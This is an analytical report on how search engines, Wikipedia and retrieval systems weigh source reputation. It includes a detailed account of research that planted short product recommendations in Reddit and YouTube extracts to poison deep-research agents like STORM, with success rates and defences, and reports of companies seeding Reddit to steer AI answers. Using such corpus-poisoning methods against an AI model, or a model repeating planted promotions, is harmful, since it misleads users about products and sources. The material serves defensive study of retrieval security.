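Spammers who can't build a reputation can use someone else's. Google states in its spam policies that it generally presumes that a page, even a new one, is as good as the rest of its domain. A presumption like this is hard to avoid because a new page has no record of its own. But it makes space on a respected domain valuable to anyone whose own site would rank badly.

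In March 2024 Google announced new rules against two ways of exploiting a site's reputation. The first, expired domain abuse, means buying a lapsed domain and using its old reputation to rank worthless pages. Google (2024) gives the example of a domain that once belonged to a medical site, and its current policies include the example of a casino page on a former elementary school's site. In the second, site reputation abuse, a third party publishes a page on a respected site mainly because the site ranks well, as when a medical site carries an advertising page about the "best casinos".

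Google's reviewers have to decide whether the host site really controls the page. They consider whether the page matches the rest of the site in appearance and quality, who takes responsibility for it, and whether the same text appears elsewhere. For example, Google would probably act against an unsigned article about CBD oil on a business publication's site if the text came from a marketplace selling the oil and none of the site's menus led to the article. It would probably not act against a news site's new cooking section by a named freelancer if the site's editors supervised the section, even if it included links that earn commission.

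None of these questions is about whether the page is true, so an accurate advertisement could break the rule and a false opinion column could comply with it. The rule also exempts forums and comment sections, where Google has a separate policy against spam by users. This is a large gap for retrieval, because Zhang and colleagues' research agents retrieved many such pages.

### The dispute in Europe

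Google began penalising sites under the site reputation rule in the United States in May 2024 and, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Site Reputation Abuse Enforcement To Europe* (2025), extended this to Europe in January 2025. Publishers objected that the rule punished a normal way to fund journalism. Stanciuc explains in *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* (2026) that many news organisations depend on sponsored sections, product reviews that earn commission and other commercial partnerships. A penalty could remove one of these from search results almost overnight. The Current reports that ActMeraki, a German media company, complained in April 2025 that the rule was affecting revenue.

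On 13 November 2025, the European Commission opened an inquiry into whether Google gave publishers fair and non-discriminatory access to its search results, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels opens probe into Google ‘demoting’ some publishers in search results* (2025). The inquiry was opened under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms. Google called it misguided in *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam* and pointed out that a German court had dismissed a similar claim. But a company that breaches the Act can be fined up to 10% of its annual worldwide turnover, and by May 2026 Google was offering changes.

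Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) announced the result on 28 August. Since 30 August, penalties under this rule have not affected results for people searching in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). There, Google may instead treat the section as separate from its host, so that over time it ranks on its own merits. The same page can now rank differently in Berlin and Boston. PYMNTS reports that EU officials welcomed the change but signalled that their scrutiny was not over. (The €890 million that the Commission fined Google in July 2026 was for other practices.)

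*Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30* (Rijo, 2026) distinguishes a penalty, which pushes a page below the place it would otherwise hold, from separation, which only takes away the help the page got from its host. Separation seems fairer, because a useful coupon page can still rank well against other coupon pages. It also corrects the actual error of applying the host's rating to a page the host had little to do with. However, Google says that separation isn't automatic and that a separated section doesn't immediately lose its host's ranking signals, so a planted page could benefit from them for some time.

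Google had also tried treating some sections of websites as standalone sites before the inquiry. In *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024), it explained that a section treated this way could lose traffic without having broken any rule.

### Extending the rules to AI answers

On 15 May 2026 Google changed its definition of spam to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Gizmodo notes that the definition had not previously mentioned AI. PPC Land (2026) points out that the update added no new rules, but made clear that the existing ones cover AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's conversational search.

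The definition covers corpus poisoning well because it depends on the intention to manipulate and doesn't require the text to be false. A company that plants accurate praise for its own product could therefore break the rules. The rules do little about honest errors, such as a sincere recommendation of toothpaste for pimples. The penalties also still apply to search results, where a site may rank lower on Google or disappear. Other companies' AI systems benefit only if they get their documents from Google.

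### What carries over to retrieval

Ranking by reputation makes an attack harder. In the four-page example, the pill shop could reach first place under PageRank by adding four empty pages, but under TrustRank it needed a link from a site that people trusted. Weighting documents by source would similarly make a RAG system harder to attack, since an attacker could no longer rely on a new domain with well-written text.

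The same rule makes trusted sites more attractive targets. The shop's owner had no reason to post on the forum until its links could improve the shop's ranking, and casino companies want space on medical sites because those sites rank well. A developer who gives a site a high weight should expect more attempts to post there, and a rating based on the site's past may become less accurate once AI systems start to use it. Google's experience also suggests limiting a rating to pages that the site's own staff control. This is stricter than rating by domain, and a web address often doesn't show who controls the page.

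This protection puts new and obscure sites at a disadvantage. The clinic in the example scored 0 under TrustRank although it had done nothing wrong, and Dong and colleagues found many accurate sites with a low PageRank. A system that ranks by reputation needs another way to find these sites, such as checking their facts.

Lowering the rank of spam protects people using a search engine better than it protects a language model. *Topical TrustRank* notes that for most queries people view only the first screen of results, typically the top ten, so a search engine protects most of its users if it pushes spam to the second page. A language model receives every passage the system keeps. If the system keeps ten, a planted page moved from first place to tenth is still in the prompt, and it must fall to eleventh or lower to be excluded. In Dekel and colleagues' tests without a defence, one planted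 text succeeded nearly as often among ten passages as among five.

Demoting a document is therefore a weaker defence in RAG than in search, unless the document drops out of the retrieved set. TrustRank's best result was that its top bands contained almost no spam, but this would help a RAG system only when enough of those highly rated sites had a page relevant to the question. A deep-research agent is even more exposed, because a page that ranks too low in one of its searches may rank high enough in another.

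Search spam usually earns money only when someone clicks on the result, and that visitor can see the site's name and leave. An attacker who plants a recommendation for a language model doesn't need anyone to visit the site if the model repeats it, and a user who doesn't open the citations may never learn where the recommendation came from.

Some systems can't use links to rank documents. The files in a hospital's collection of guidelines, for example, may rarely link to each other, so there would be too few links for PageRank or TrustRank to be useful. The system's developer would have to rely on other evidence about each document's origin, such as who approved it and when.

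## How do Wikipedia's rules on sources work, and what have they achieved?

Search engines calculate a site's reputation with a formula, whereas Wikipedia's volunteer editors debate it in public and write down what they agree. Since 2018, editors of the English-language site have summarised these decisions in the perennial sources list, which covers outlets that are repeatedly debated. A developer could copy the list into a retrieval system in an afternoon and get hundreds of free ratings, but the editors wrote it for people who would also read the qualifications attached to the ratings.

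### How a dispute becomes a rating

Wikipedia has three core policies on content. Readers must be able to check information against a reliable source, editors may not publish their own research, and articles must take a neutral point of view, which means fairly representing the significant views "published by reliable sources". To apply all three, editors need a way to decide which sources are reliable. Under the reliable-sources guideline, which dates from 2005, they should use independent, published sources with a reputation for accuracy and fact-checking, but they can't tell from the guideline alone whether a particular newspaper deserves that reputation.

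An editor who doubts a source can raise it on a public noticeboard. In a major dispute, someone may open a request for comment, which invites the whole community to take part. A proposal usually needs the support of about two-thirds of the participants, who must also show knowledge of Wikipedia's rules in their arguments. The perennial sources list then summarises the result and links to the discussion.

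Wikipedia's *Reliable sources/Perennial sources* warns in its introduction that it lists only sources that editors have repeatedly discussed. A respected journal that nobody has challenged may therefore be missing. It also warns that consensus can change. Editors can reopen a case, and the list marks old discussions as stale.

| Category | What it means for editors | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | They can normally cite it | The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal, Al Jazeera |
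| No consensus, or additional considerations | They should look closely at the particular case | China Daily, National Review, Salon |
| Generally unreliable | They should normally avoid it, and never use it for claims about a living person | Daily Kos, The Federalist, Amazon reviews |
| Deprecated | They generally may not cite it for facts | Daily Mail, Occupy Democrats, RT |
| Blacklisted | The software rejects links to it | Natural News, The Points Guy |

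Turning these categories into scores from 5 down to 1 would be a mistake, because the scores would hide differences between sources in the same category. According to Wikipedia's further classification of perennial sources, the second category groups sources that call for the same caution, though the reasons can differ. Editors may disagree about one outlet and agree that another is good only under certain conditions, but both would score 4.

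### Discouraging, deprecating and blocking

When editors rate a source generally unreliable, they discourage its use but don't prevent it. Deprecation adds some automatic enforcement. According to an archived 2021 copy of Wikipedia's deprecated sources page, registered users who cite a deprecated source may see a warning but can still save the citation, while the software may undo the same edit by someone without an account. The software rejects links to blacklisted sites and shows an error message.

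Blacklisting is mainly a defence against spam, according to Wikipedia's deprecated sources page, so a blacklisted site isn't necessarily less accurate than a deprecated one. In February 2026, editors blacklisted archive.today, which stores copies of web pages, after it had altered some copies and carried out a cyberattack. They then began removing about 695,000 links to it. Some sites are both deprecated and blacklisted, including Breitbart News, which editors can link to only with approval.

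Wikipedia still allows some uses of deprecated sources. Under its perennial sources list, editors can't cite Occupy Democrats, a left-wing site, for facts, but they can cite it for opinions if they attribute them.

### The Daily Mail decision

The Daily Mail, a British tabloid, became the first deprecated source in February 2017. Supporters of the ban argued that the paper had a record of poor fact-checking, sensationalism and invention. The ban passed despite objections that the Mail was reliable on some subjects and might have been more reliable in the past. Editors generally may not cite it for facts, especially when a better source exists, or use its coverage as evidence that a subject deserves an article. They can still cite it in an article about the Mail itself.

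The Mail strongly objected. An editorial in The Times argued that Wikipedia's editors seemed less concerned about accuracy than hostile to the Mail's opinions, and that all newspapers make errors and have a duty to correct them. Jimmy Wales, a co-founder of Wikipedia, defended the ban because the paper had run stories that weren't true. Editors reaffirmed the ban in 2018 and deprecated the Mail's sister paper, The Mail on Sunday, in 2020.

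The opponents were right that a blanket rule excludes the Mail's accurate stories along with the false ones. The case for such a rule is mostly practical. According to the deprecated sources page, deprecation exists mainly to save editors from repeating the same argument. Editors also lose little when other newspapers have reported the same fact, because they can look for one of those reports. A retrieval system may not look for a replacement, as Zhang and colleagues found when they blocked user-generated sites for a research agent.

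### What a copy of the list would lose

Many ratings apply only to certain subjects or dates. Here are some that a table with one score per domain couldn't represent:

| Source | Subject or period | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News | Politics and science | Generally unreliable |
| Fox News | Other subjects | Generally reliable |
| New York Post | Entertainment | Marginally reliable |
| New York Post | Other subjects | Generally unreliable |
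| Anti-Defamation League | Israeli–Palestinian conflict | Generally unreliable |
| Anti-Defamation League | US hate groups and extremism | Generally reliable |
| CNET | Before October 2020 | Generally reliable |
| CNET | October 2020 to October 2022 | No consensus |
| CNET | Since November 2022 | Generally unreliable |

The technology site CNET lost its good rating after it changed owners and then published a batch of error-filled articles written by AI. A developer who blocked cnet.com would also block two decades of reviews that Wikipedia's editors consider sound. Editors also make exceptions for individual authors. For example, they haven't agreed on whether the group blog Boing Boing is reliable, but they consider one of its writers, Cory Doctorow, generally reliable on copyright law.

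The ratings are also meant for writing an encyclopedia, not for answering questions. Baigutanova, Myung and colleagues (2023) mention in *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia* that a site where scientists post papers before peer review is rated generally unreliable. An encyclopedia can wait for the reviewed version, but someone asking about last month's research may need the early one. Wikipedia itself has the same rating, presumably because an encyclopedia can't support its claims by citing itself, so a developer who blocked every generally unreliable site would also block Wikipedia.

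A source's rating on Wikipedia's list is not a blanket approval or ban. Editors still have to judge whether a generally reliable newspaper supports the particular claim, and they aren't meant to delete every citation to a poorly rated source on sight. The list also covers little of what Wikipedia cites. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025) reports that only 23% of English articles cite any source on it.

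A developer could keep more of the detail by storing each rating with its subject, dates and permitted uses. The system would then have to identify the subject of each question and the date of each document, which is feasible. A rule like the one for Occupy Democrats would be harder to follow, because the model would have to present the site's claims as opinions every time it used them.

### Effects on English Wikipedia

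Baigutanova and colleagues measured how references changed between 2010 and 2020, using 20,000 random articles and the 10,000 most viewed. They calculated two figures for each saved version of an article:

reference need = sentences that lack a necessary citation ÷ sentences that need one

reference risk = citations to deprecated or blacklisted sources ÷ all citations

A machine-learning model classified sentences by whether they needed a citation. Reference need fell by about 20 percentage points over the decade, but most of that decade came before the list. Reference risk never reached 1%, so it had little room to fall. It began to drop in the random articles in 2018, the year the list started, but had already begun to drop in the most-viewed articles in 2016, so the list can't be the whole cause.

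A comparison with outside lists gives better evidence of whether Wikipedia's list of deprecated and blacklisted sources works. The share of articles citing at least one source on Wikipedia's list was 0.95% before the list existed and 0.17% in March 2022, which still left about 11,000 articles. The share citing a site on an outside list of 791 misleading, clickbait and satirical news sites stayed at 0.65%. If editors had become more careful about all sources, both shares should have fallen. Listing a source therefore seems to reduce citations to it, but apparently not to bad sites that aren't listed. Some of the fall might have happened anyway, since editors tend to list the sources they already want to remove.

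Editors also removed references to a source faster after a ruling against it. Baigutanova and colleagues compared the year before a source was deprecated or blacklisted with the year after, and the median time a reference stayed up before someone removed it fell from 146 days to 45. They left out the Daily Mail and The Sun, whose status editors had debated several times. The median may also leave out the references that lasted longest, because a reference that nobody removes has no removal date.

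Popular articles were more likely to improve than obscure ones. The odds that reference risk fell over the decade were 9.6 times as high for a most-viewed article as for a random one. Part of this gap may arise because an article with no risky references can't improve, but more visits from editors probably also help. Good source ratings protect an article only if someone applies them, and an AI system answering a question about an obscure subject may retrieve an article that few editors have checked.

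New editors may learn the rules by working alongside experienced ones. In the random articles, newcomers who had edited the same page on the same day as an experienced editor later increased reference risk less than other newcomers did. But the difference was under half a percentage point, and there was no such benefit in the popular articles.

All of these figures measure whether editors follow their own list. Baigutanova and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check whether a cited source supports the claim, and they didn't test whether the claims were true. Better sources probably make articles more accurate, but these figures don't show by how much.

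### Other languages

Each language edition has its own editors, who can reach different decisions. Baigutanova, Saez-Trumper and colleagues examined 5.2 million articles in 314 editions for *A Comparative Study of Reference Reliability in Multiple Language Editions of Wikipedia* (2023). In May 2023, only 12 editions had a perennial sources list, and editors were actively maintaining just six of them. The English list covered 1,156 domains, compared with 211 for the Chinese list, 60 for the Russian and 51 for the Swedish. Editors in 181 languages were still citing the Daily Mail.

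English Wikipedia blacklists the Russian news site Lenta.ru, but Russian and Armenian articles cite it often. Russian editors may know more about which of its reports to trust, or they may have few independent sources to choose from, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which. A developer who applied the English list to questions in Russian would be siding with the English editors without knowing which explanation is right.

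Poor sources can also spread through translation. Among articles that cited a deprecated or blacklisted source, 73% of those in Uzbek and 58% of those in Hebrew began as translations. If English editors later delete a bad reference, the translated article may keep it, and smaller editions have fewer editors to notice it.

Written rules alone don't guarantee a good result either. Croatian Wikipedia shares the English edition's core rules, yet it has lent credence to pseudohistory and anti-LGBT rhetoric.

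### How the neutrality rule changed in practice

English Wikipedia used to treat fringe ideas much more gently. Early versions of its homeopathy article reported what advocates and critics said, and editors frowned on taking a side. By 2020 the article's first line described homeopathy as pseudoscientific. A political scientist took each year-end version of 63 articles on subjects linked to pseudoscience, conspiracy theories or extremism, and rated the openings on a five-step scale from presenting a fringe view as normal to rejecting it outright. The articles showed a clear trend towards rejection, and none moved the other way.

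This happened mainly because editors reinterpreted the neutrality rule. Editors who wanted more sympathetic treatment of fringe views lost important disputes over climate change and pseudoscience in 2005 and 2006. Many later left, were banned or accepted the new reading, which made it easier for the other side to win the next dispute. By 2017 there were too few of them to block the ban on the Daily Mail, and editors deprecated another 38 sources over the next four years. Outside events such as the 2016 US election are a weaker explanation, because the change had begun a decade earlier.

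For a reader who wants to know whether homeopathy works, this was an improvement. But the same process could drive out editors who are right, or who hold a reasonable view on a question that evidence can't settle. The remaining editors would then agree more, but their agreement would be weaker evidence that they are right. The 63 articles can't show how often this happens, because they all concern subjects that people had linked to fringe ideas.

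### The charge of political bias

Larry Sanger, Wikipedia's co-founder, wrote the neutrality rule and intended articles to describe disputes without settling them. *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (2025) reports that in 2021 he called the site a tool of the dominant ideology and blamed this partly on its reliance on official sources.

The strongest part of the argument is that the neutrality rule can't correct a bias in the source ratings. The rule requires a fair account of the views in reliable sources. If editors wrongly reject the main outlets on one side of a dispute, an article can omit that side's views and still follow the rule. Suppose The New York Times calls a claim a conspiracy theory and the New York Post disagrees. Editors once would have reported both positions, but now they can state the Times's description as fact.

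Critics also point to the ratings of particular sources. Wikipedia's editors rate CNN, MS NOW (formerly MSNBC) and the Southern Poverty Law Center, a liberal advocacy group, as generally reliable. They rate Fox News as generally unreliable on politics, and they have both deprecated and blacklisted the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Senator Ted Cruz raised the list in an October 2025 letter to the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, and the conservative Media Research Center has called it a blacklist. Others object that nobody knows who the volunteer editors are or what qualifies them to judge.

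Editors reply that they judge accuracy, not politics. In 2010 they decided that Fox News was biased but still generally reliable, and they lowered its rating on politics and science only after disputes over its coverage of subjects including COVID-19 and climate change. The Wall Street Journal, The Times and The Daily Telegraph have the top rating despite their conservative opinion pages. Editors have also deprecated the left-wing outlets Occupy Democrats, The Grayzone and MintPress News. Anyone can read the discussions and check the reasoning, which few commercial raters allow.

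Neither set of examples settles the matter. A fair test would compare how editors rate left-leaning and right-leaning outlets that have the same error rate. Outside ratings provide a rough check, but they disagree. Media Bias/Fact Check once gave The Guardian and Fox News the same grade for factual reporting, "mixed", although Wikipedia's editors rate The Guardian generally reliable. Lin and colleagues' combined score puts The Guardian well above Fox News, which supports the editors.

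The dispute over the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US group that campaigns against antisemitism, shows how much a summary can leave out. In 2024, 120 editors debated its reliability for two months. An administrator concluded that it had published uncorrected misinformation about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and often treated criticism of Israel's government as antisemitism. Editors lowered its reliability rating on the conflict, including on whether pro-Palestinian activists are antisemitic, but not on extremism in the United States. They also decided that its database of hate symbols was reliable for basic facts about a symbol but not for the symbol's history.

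The ADL called the decision part of a campaign to delegitimise it, and more than 40 Jewish organisations objected. The Wikimedia Foundation replied that it doesn't intervene in such ratings. The critics can reasonably say that rejecting a leading Jewish organisation's judgement of what is antisemitic takes a side in a political dispute. The editors can reply that an advocacy group shouldn't get to settle a dispute it takes part in. Either way, a developer who copied the decision as "ADL: unreliable" would misstate it.

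### The political lean of cited news

Yang and Colavizza (2022), in *Polarization and reliability of news sources in Wikipedia*, studied 29.3 million citations from English Wikipedia in May 2020. To estimate an outlet's politics, they used the politics of its Facebook audience:

lean = −2 × very liberal − 1 × liberal + 1 × conservative + 2 × very conservative

Each term uses that group's share of the audience, and moderates count as 0. An outlet whose audience was 20% very liberal, 30% liberal, 30% moderate, 15% conservative and 5% very conservative would score −0.45. Wikipedia's citations averaged −0.51, and the average was similar across subjects.

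The outlets' reliability, as Media Bias/Fact Check rates it, doesn't explain this lean. Yang and Colavizza tested whether the more accurate outlets had more liberal readers and found no clear pattern. Compared with "mostly factual" outlets, those rated "high" leaned 0.09 further left, but those rated "very high" leaned 0.16 further right and those rated "mixed" leaned 0.20 further left.

The result is still weak evidence that editors are biased. An outlet can have liberal readers without slanting its news. The researchers also didn't compare the citations with the news available to cite. If the large English-language outlets that cover most events have mostly liberal audiences, editors who chose among them at random would also get a negative average. Only 16.6% of all citations had a score for political lean.

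The study also cannot show what effect the list had, because the data come from one month, before editors first downgraded Fox News. A better study would follow the average before and after each ruling. It would also have to look at how editors use a citation, since an article may quote a partisan outlet to criticise it.

### An encyclopedia without these rules

Grokipedia offers a comparison. Elon Musk's company xAI launched it in October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia, which he considered biased. The company's language model, Grok, writes the articles and picks the citations, without following Wikipedia's ratings. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, collected 883,858 articles, nearly the whole site, within days of the launch and compared them with Wikipedia's. (Triedman also works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise.)

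| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to generally reliable sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to generally unreliable sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles citing a blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| Citations to domains scoring 0.6 or more on Lin and colleagues' list | 27.4% | 21.3% |

The first three rows measure Grokipedia against rules it never adopted, and Wikipedia's software blocks most new links to blacklisted sites. Grokipedia also has about twice as many citations, which gives each article more chances to include a bad one. The last row is the fairest comparison because it uses outside ratings and shares of citations. Wikipedia still does better on it, but by a smaller margin. Most citations on both sites had no rating.

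Grokipedia cited a few especially bad sources, including the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront (42 times) and the conspiracy site InfoWars (34 times). Wikipedia cited neither. Grokipedia also linked to 1,050 conversations between Grok and users of X. In one, a user asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt, and Grokipedia's article on him repeated a claim from the reply, citing the conversation as its source. Grok was in effect citing itself, which Wikipedia's rules are partly meant to prevent.

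Researchers disagree about Grokipedia's use of academic work. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 19 academic sites among its 100 most-cited domains, compared with two for Wikipedia. In an October 2026 update to *Epistemic Substitution* (2025), Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert found that Grokipedia relied proportionally less than Wikipedia on academic and news sources, and more on user-generated content, think tanks and campaign groups. They classified nearly 600,000 citations in 1,000 pairs of heavily edited articles by the type of work cited. This method is better than counting domains because it  counts a scholarly book on Google Books as academic. But Grokipedia had also changed between the two studies, and they cover different articles.

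Dropping Wikipedia's rules hasn't made Grokipedia neutral. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) cites earlier research in which both encyclopedias mostly framed subjects from the left, Grokipedia slightly less so. In *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, Koch and Posztos (2026) compared the two encyclopedias' biographies of 1,614 US politicians in November 2026, using a program that estimates whether a sentence's author supports conservatives or liberals. For politicians who had served in Congress, the program's estimates followed voting records about twice as strongly on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia (slopes of 0.437 and 0.210). Grokipedia's biographies of strong conservatives therefore read as more conservative than Wikipedia's, and its biographies of strong liberals as more liberal.

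The program can't distinguish an author who shares a politician's views from one who only describes them, so some of this difference may come from Grokipedia's longer descriptions. None of these comparisons can isolate the effect of Wikipedia's rules, because the two sites also differ in who writes them, who owns them and how long their articles are.

AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times by March 2026, according to research that Koch and Posztos cite. Grokipedia has not reviewed its users' suggested edits since around April, and Wikipedia's editors have deprecated it as a source. A retrieval system that gives every encyclopedia the same initial reliability rating would start by trusting Grokipedia as much as Wikipedia.

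## What happens when attackers post on trusted sites?

A stranger can post text on Reddit, Wikipedia or YouTube that a retrieval system will credit to the site, and so benefit from a reputation that other people earned. Researchers at Cornell have simulated this tactic against AI agents, and companies already use it on Reddit to promote supplements, skincare and apps.

### Altering pages that agents already read

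Zhang and colleagues at Cornell gave 176 questions on 11 topics to three open deep-research agents (STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink). The topics included cancelling a broadband contract, choosing antivirus software and finding a place for brunch. They first recorded which user-generated pages each agent kept retrieving for each topic. They then chose one of these pages, invented a product or business, had a language model write about 13 words recommending it, and ran the questions again. They posted nothing on the live web. Their software added the recommendation to the search engine's short extract from the chosen page before the agent received it, and only when a search returned that page.

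These are the results when they altered one page per topic:

| Agent | Altered page reached the agent | Report named the item, when the page reached the agent | Report named the item, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| STORM | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| Co-STORM | 61% | 51% | 31% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 38% | 22% |

In each row, the third percentage is the product of the first two. The paper's abstract gives 38–51% as the share of reports that cited the planted text, but in the detailed results that range is the share of reports that named the item when the page had reached the agent. Overall, the attack succeeded in 22–37% of runs. The attack in PoisonedRAG succeeded much more often, but it used five planted texts to target a question chosen in advance, while this one used a single sentence on one page to affect many differently worded questions.

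Altering three pages per topic raised the overall rate to 33–46%. OmniThink was the most resistant agent, apparently because it passes on only the three passages most similar to the subject of each section. Its designers intended this filter to select relevant text, but it also kept out some of the planted text.

The results also varied by subject. When the page reached the agent, an invented roadside-assistance service appeared in 45–100% of reports, depending on the agent, and an invented cryptocurrency in 0–30%. Zhang and colleagues suspect models are more sceptical of unknown cryptocurrencies. For weight-loss supplements, the altered page never reached any of the agents, probably because health authorities and similar sources dominate those search results.

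That protection is much weaker for supplements that authorities have written little about. In a later test, the researchers took 460 questions from Reddit posts about such compounds and tried to make Co-STORM recommend one that doesn't exist. The planted text reached the agent for 99 questions, and 46 of the 460 reports (10%) named the invented compound.

Some of the study's choices favoured the attacker. The researchers picked the pages from the agents' own search records, which an outsider wouldn't have. They assumed that the search engine would include the planted words in its extract, although it could have chosen another part of the page. The agents wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and newer models may be harder to fool. The researchers also counted an attack as successful even if the report named the item without endorsing it, and Dahal and Xiong's work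 on TrustRAG shows that mentions can far outnumber endorsements.

In a second test, designed to be harder for the attacker, the researchers gave the agents whole Reddit threads with about 130 planted words at the very end, where a model is least likely to use them. With three altered pages per topic, 18–31% of reports named the item, compared with 33–46% when the agents saw only short extracts. Diluting the planted text to less than 4% of what the agents retrieved weakened the attack but didn't stop it.

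Zhang and colleagues couldn't run the attack on commercial agents without putting false text on the live web, so they counted the agents' citations. Gemini Deep Research cited user-generated pages far more often than OpenAI Deep Research did. In every topic, Gemini cited at least one such page repeatedly, and it cited one YouTube video for 19 questions about cancelling a contract. An attacker who could add text to pages like these would have a good chance of reaching Gemini. OpenAI's agent seems much less exposed, though it may read pages that it doesn't cite. It also cited only about four pages per report, compared with 29 for Gemini.

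### How the defences did

Blocking eight sites with user-generated content, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, stopped the attack. This result was guaranteed because the researchers altered only pages on those sites. A real attacker could post on a forum that isn't on the blocklist or break into an ordinary website.

The measured loss was small. The average number of citations in Co-STORM's reports fell from 14.9 to 12.9, and an automated grader's score barely changed, though Zhang and colleagues think the score understates the loss. Their measure of the variety of sources fell from 0.604 to 0.585, but it doesn't fully capture what is distinctive about first-person accounts. Someone who wants to cancel a contract may learn more from a customer who has done it than from the company's help page. It would be better to ask people with that problem whether the report helped them solve it.

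Detectors based on perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model, did badly. The researchers compared 300 extracts containing planted text with 300 genuine ones of the same length. The best of three detectors could tell a planted extract from a genuine one 67.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did this only by treating fluent text as suspicious, because the planted text was more fluent than genuine forum posts. The usual filter removes surprising text, so it would remove more genuine posts than planted ones, and reversing it would penalise members who write well.

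The researchers also compared each successfully poisoned report with the clean report on the same question. The two were more alike (average similarity 0.86–0.89) than clean reports on different questions within a topic (0.72–0.80). Reports on the same question should be more alike anyway, so two clean reports on the same question would have been a better baseline. Still, the conclusion is probably right, because the attack may change only a sentence or two, and a developer wouldn't normally have a clean report to compare against.

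The most obvious text filter is a language model that checks each retrieved page for covert promotion. Zhang and colleagues estimated how many extra model calls this would take, but didn't report how many planted texts it would catch. They give good reasons to expect the filter to struggle, such as the number of honest posts that recommend a product by name. But their tests don't show that screening by a capable model fails, and don't fully support their claim that no defence works without making reports worse.

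### Companies posting on Reddit

In late May 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit community about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new standalone posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. "Companies are using us for AEO," they wrote, according to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*. AEO, or AI-engine optimisation, means trying to get a product into AI systems' answers. The peptides that members discuss range from approved drugs to compounds tested only in animals.

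PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* (2026) describes campaigns that start with a broad question, attract a real debate among members and then slip a brand into the replies. Most of the text and many of the votes in such a thread are genuine, so a community's interest in it is not evidence that its recommendations are honest. The accounts have histories that look ordinary, and TechSpot reports that some belong to real people whom companies pay or reward for posting.

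The r/biohackers moderators now allow both subjects only in weekly threads. The rule limits new promotion but can't remove what AI systems have already taken from older threads. One moderator worried about punishing members who mean no harm.

Other communities have tried narrower rules. The Verge's *Can Reddit fend off a new wave of AI SEO spam?* describes an account that praised one brand's skin spray in several communities, including in threads about unrelated products. A member of r/SkincareAddiction noticed, and the moderators now hold any post that names the brand until one of them checks it. Moderators of the weight-loss community r/loseit filter a list of brands. On r/indieheads, a music community, moderators found accounts they believed record labels were secretly running, and they now let labels post under verified names.

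These moderators use both kinds of evidence. The skin-spray comment looked innocent by itself, but the account's history showed that it wasn't. The brand filter then checks only the text. This could be unfair to a company whose customers sincerely like its product, or whose rival posts fake praise to get the company onto the list. Maya Adivi, an r/SkincareAddiction moderator, told The Verge that she had become more suspicious of small brands, although she would like to see more of them.

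A single recommendation is much harder to judge when the account's history contains no clues. In 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, Zhang points out that real people recommend restaurants too, so moderators can't ban a comment just because it might influence an AI system. Harold Triedman, another of the Cornell researchers, adds that the agents rely on the judgement of Reddit's moderators and Wikipedia's editors, who are under growing pressure from companies.

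### How long planted posts last

An attack through a trusted site works only while the text stays up or an AI system keeps a copy. Zhang and colleagues didn't test how long planted posts stay up before moderators remove them, and other evidence is patchy.

Reddit removes a lot of spam. According to The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026), its automated systems caught 25,000 spam posts and comments a day in the first quarter of 2026, and users saw 20% less spam than a year earlier. Volunteer moderators made more than half of all removals in the second half of 2025. Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* adds that Reddit cancels nearly two million fake votes a day. These figures don't show how much spam Reddit misses. To find out, Reddit would have to investigate a random sample of the posts that stay up.

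Removal can also come too late. Shanzila Ahmed, whose company helps brands get into AI answers, told Bloomberg that ChatGPT had cited some of the company's posts within a day. Reddit later removed some of these, but Ahmed kept posting new ones.

An experiment on persuasion gives a rough idea of how many fake accounts survive. In 2024 and 2025, University of Zurich researchers secretly ran 34 AI-written accounts on the Reddit community r/changemyview. Reddit hid the posts of 21 of them within two weeks, but the other 13 carried on. The accounts posted about 1,700 comments in total. They argued about opinions rather than selling anything, so a marketer's accounts might fare worse.

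*Reddit GEO in 2026* (Tousseyn, 2026) describes a test by OtterlyAI, which sells software for tracking brands in AI answers. The company created four Reddit communities and used bots to give three of them fake votes, fake comments or both. After 60 days, its communities ranked sixth for AI citations in a comparison with 126 established ones. Reddit banned all four around 22 June 2026. AI systems kept citing them, less and less often, until ChatGPT changed in early August, almost seven weeks after the ban.

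This is a company's account of its own experiment, and its figures don't always agree (it gives the number of citations as both 474 and 3,740). But the company has little reason to exaggerate a failure in which it lost all four communities. Reddit's moderation worked after about two months, and the AI systems took several more weeks to reflect the change.

Reddit told 404 Media that it has been removing fake accounts and manipulated posts for 20 years and will ask suspicious automated accounts to prove that a person is behind them. Google told The Verge that Reddit gets no special preference in its rankings and that it has kept search results "99% spam-free for years". If that means that 1% of results are spam, and they are spread evenly, a system that reads ten results will encounter at least one spam page for

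1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%

of questions. For an agent that reads 28 pages, as STORM did on average, the figure is 25%. Spam isn't spread evenly, of course. It is probably rarer for questions about history and more common for questions about what to buy.

### Buying a reputation, or earning one to abuse it

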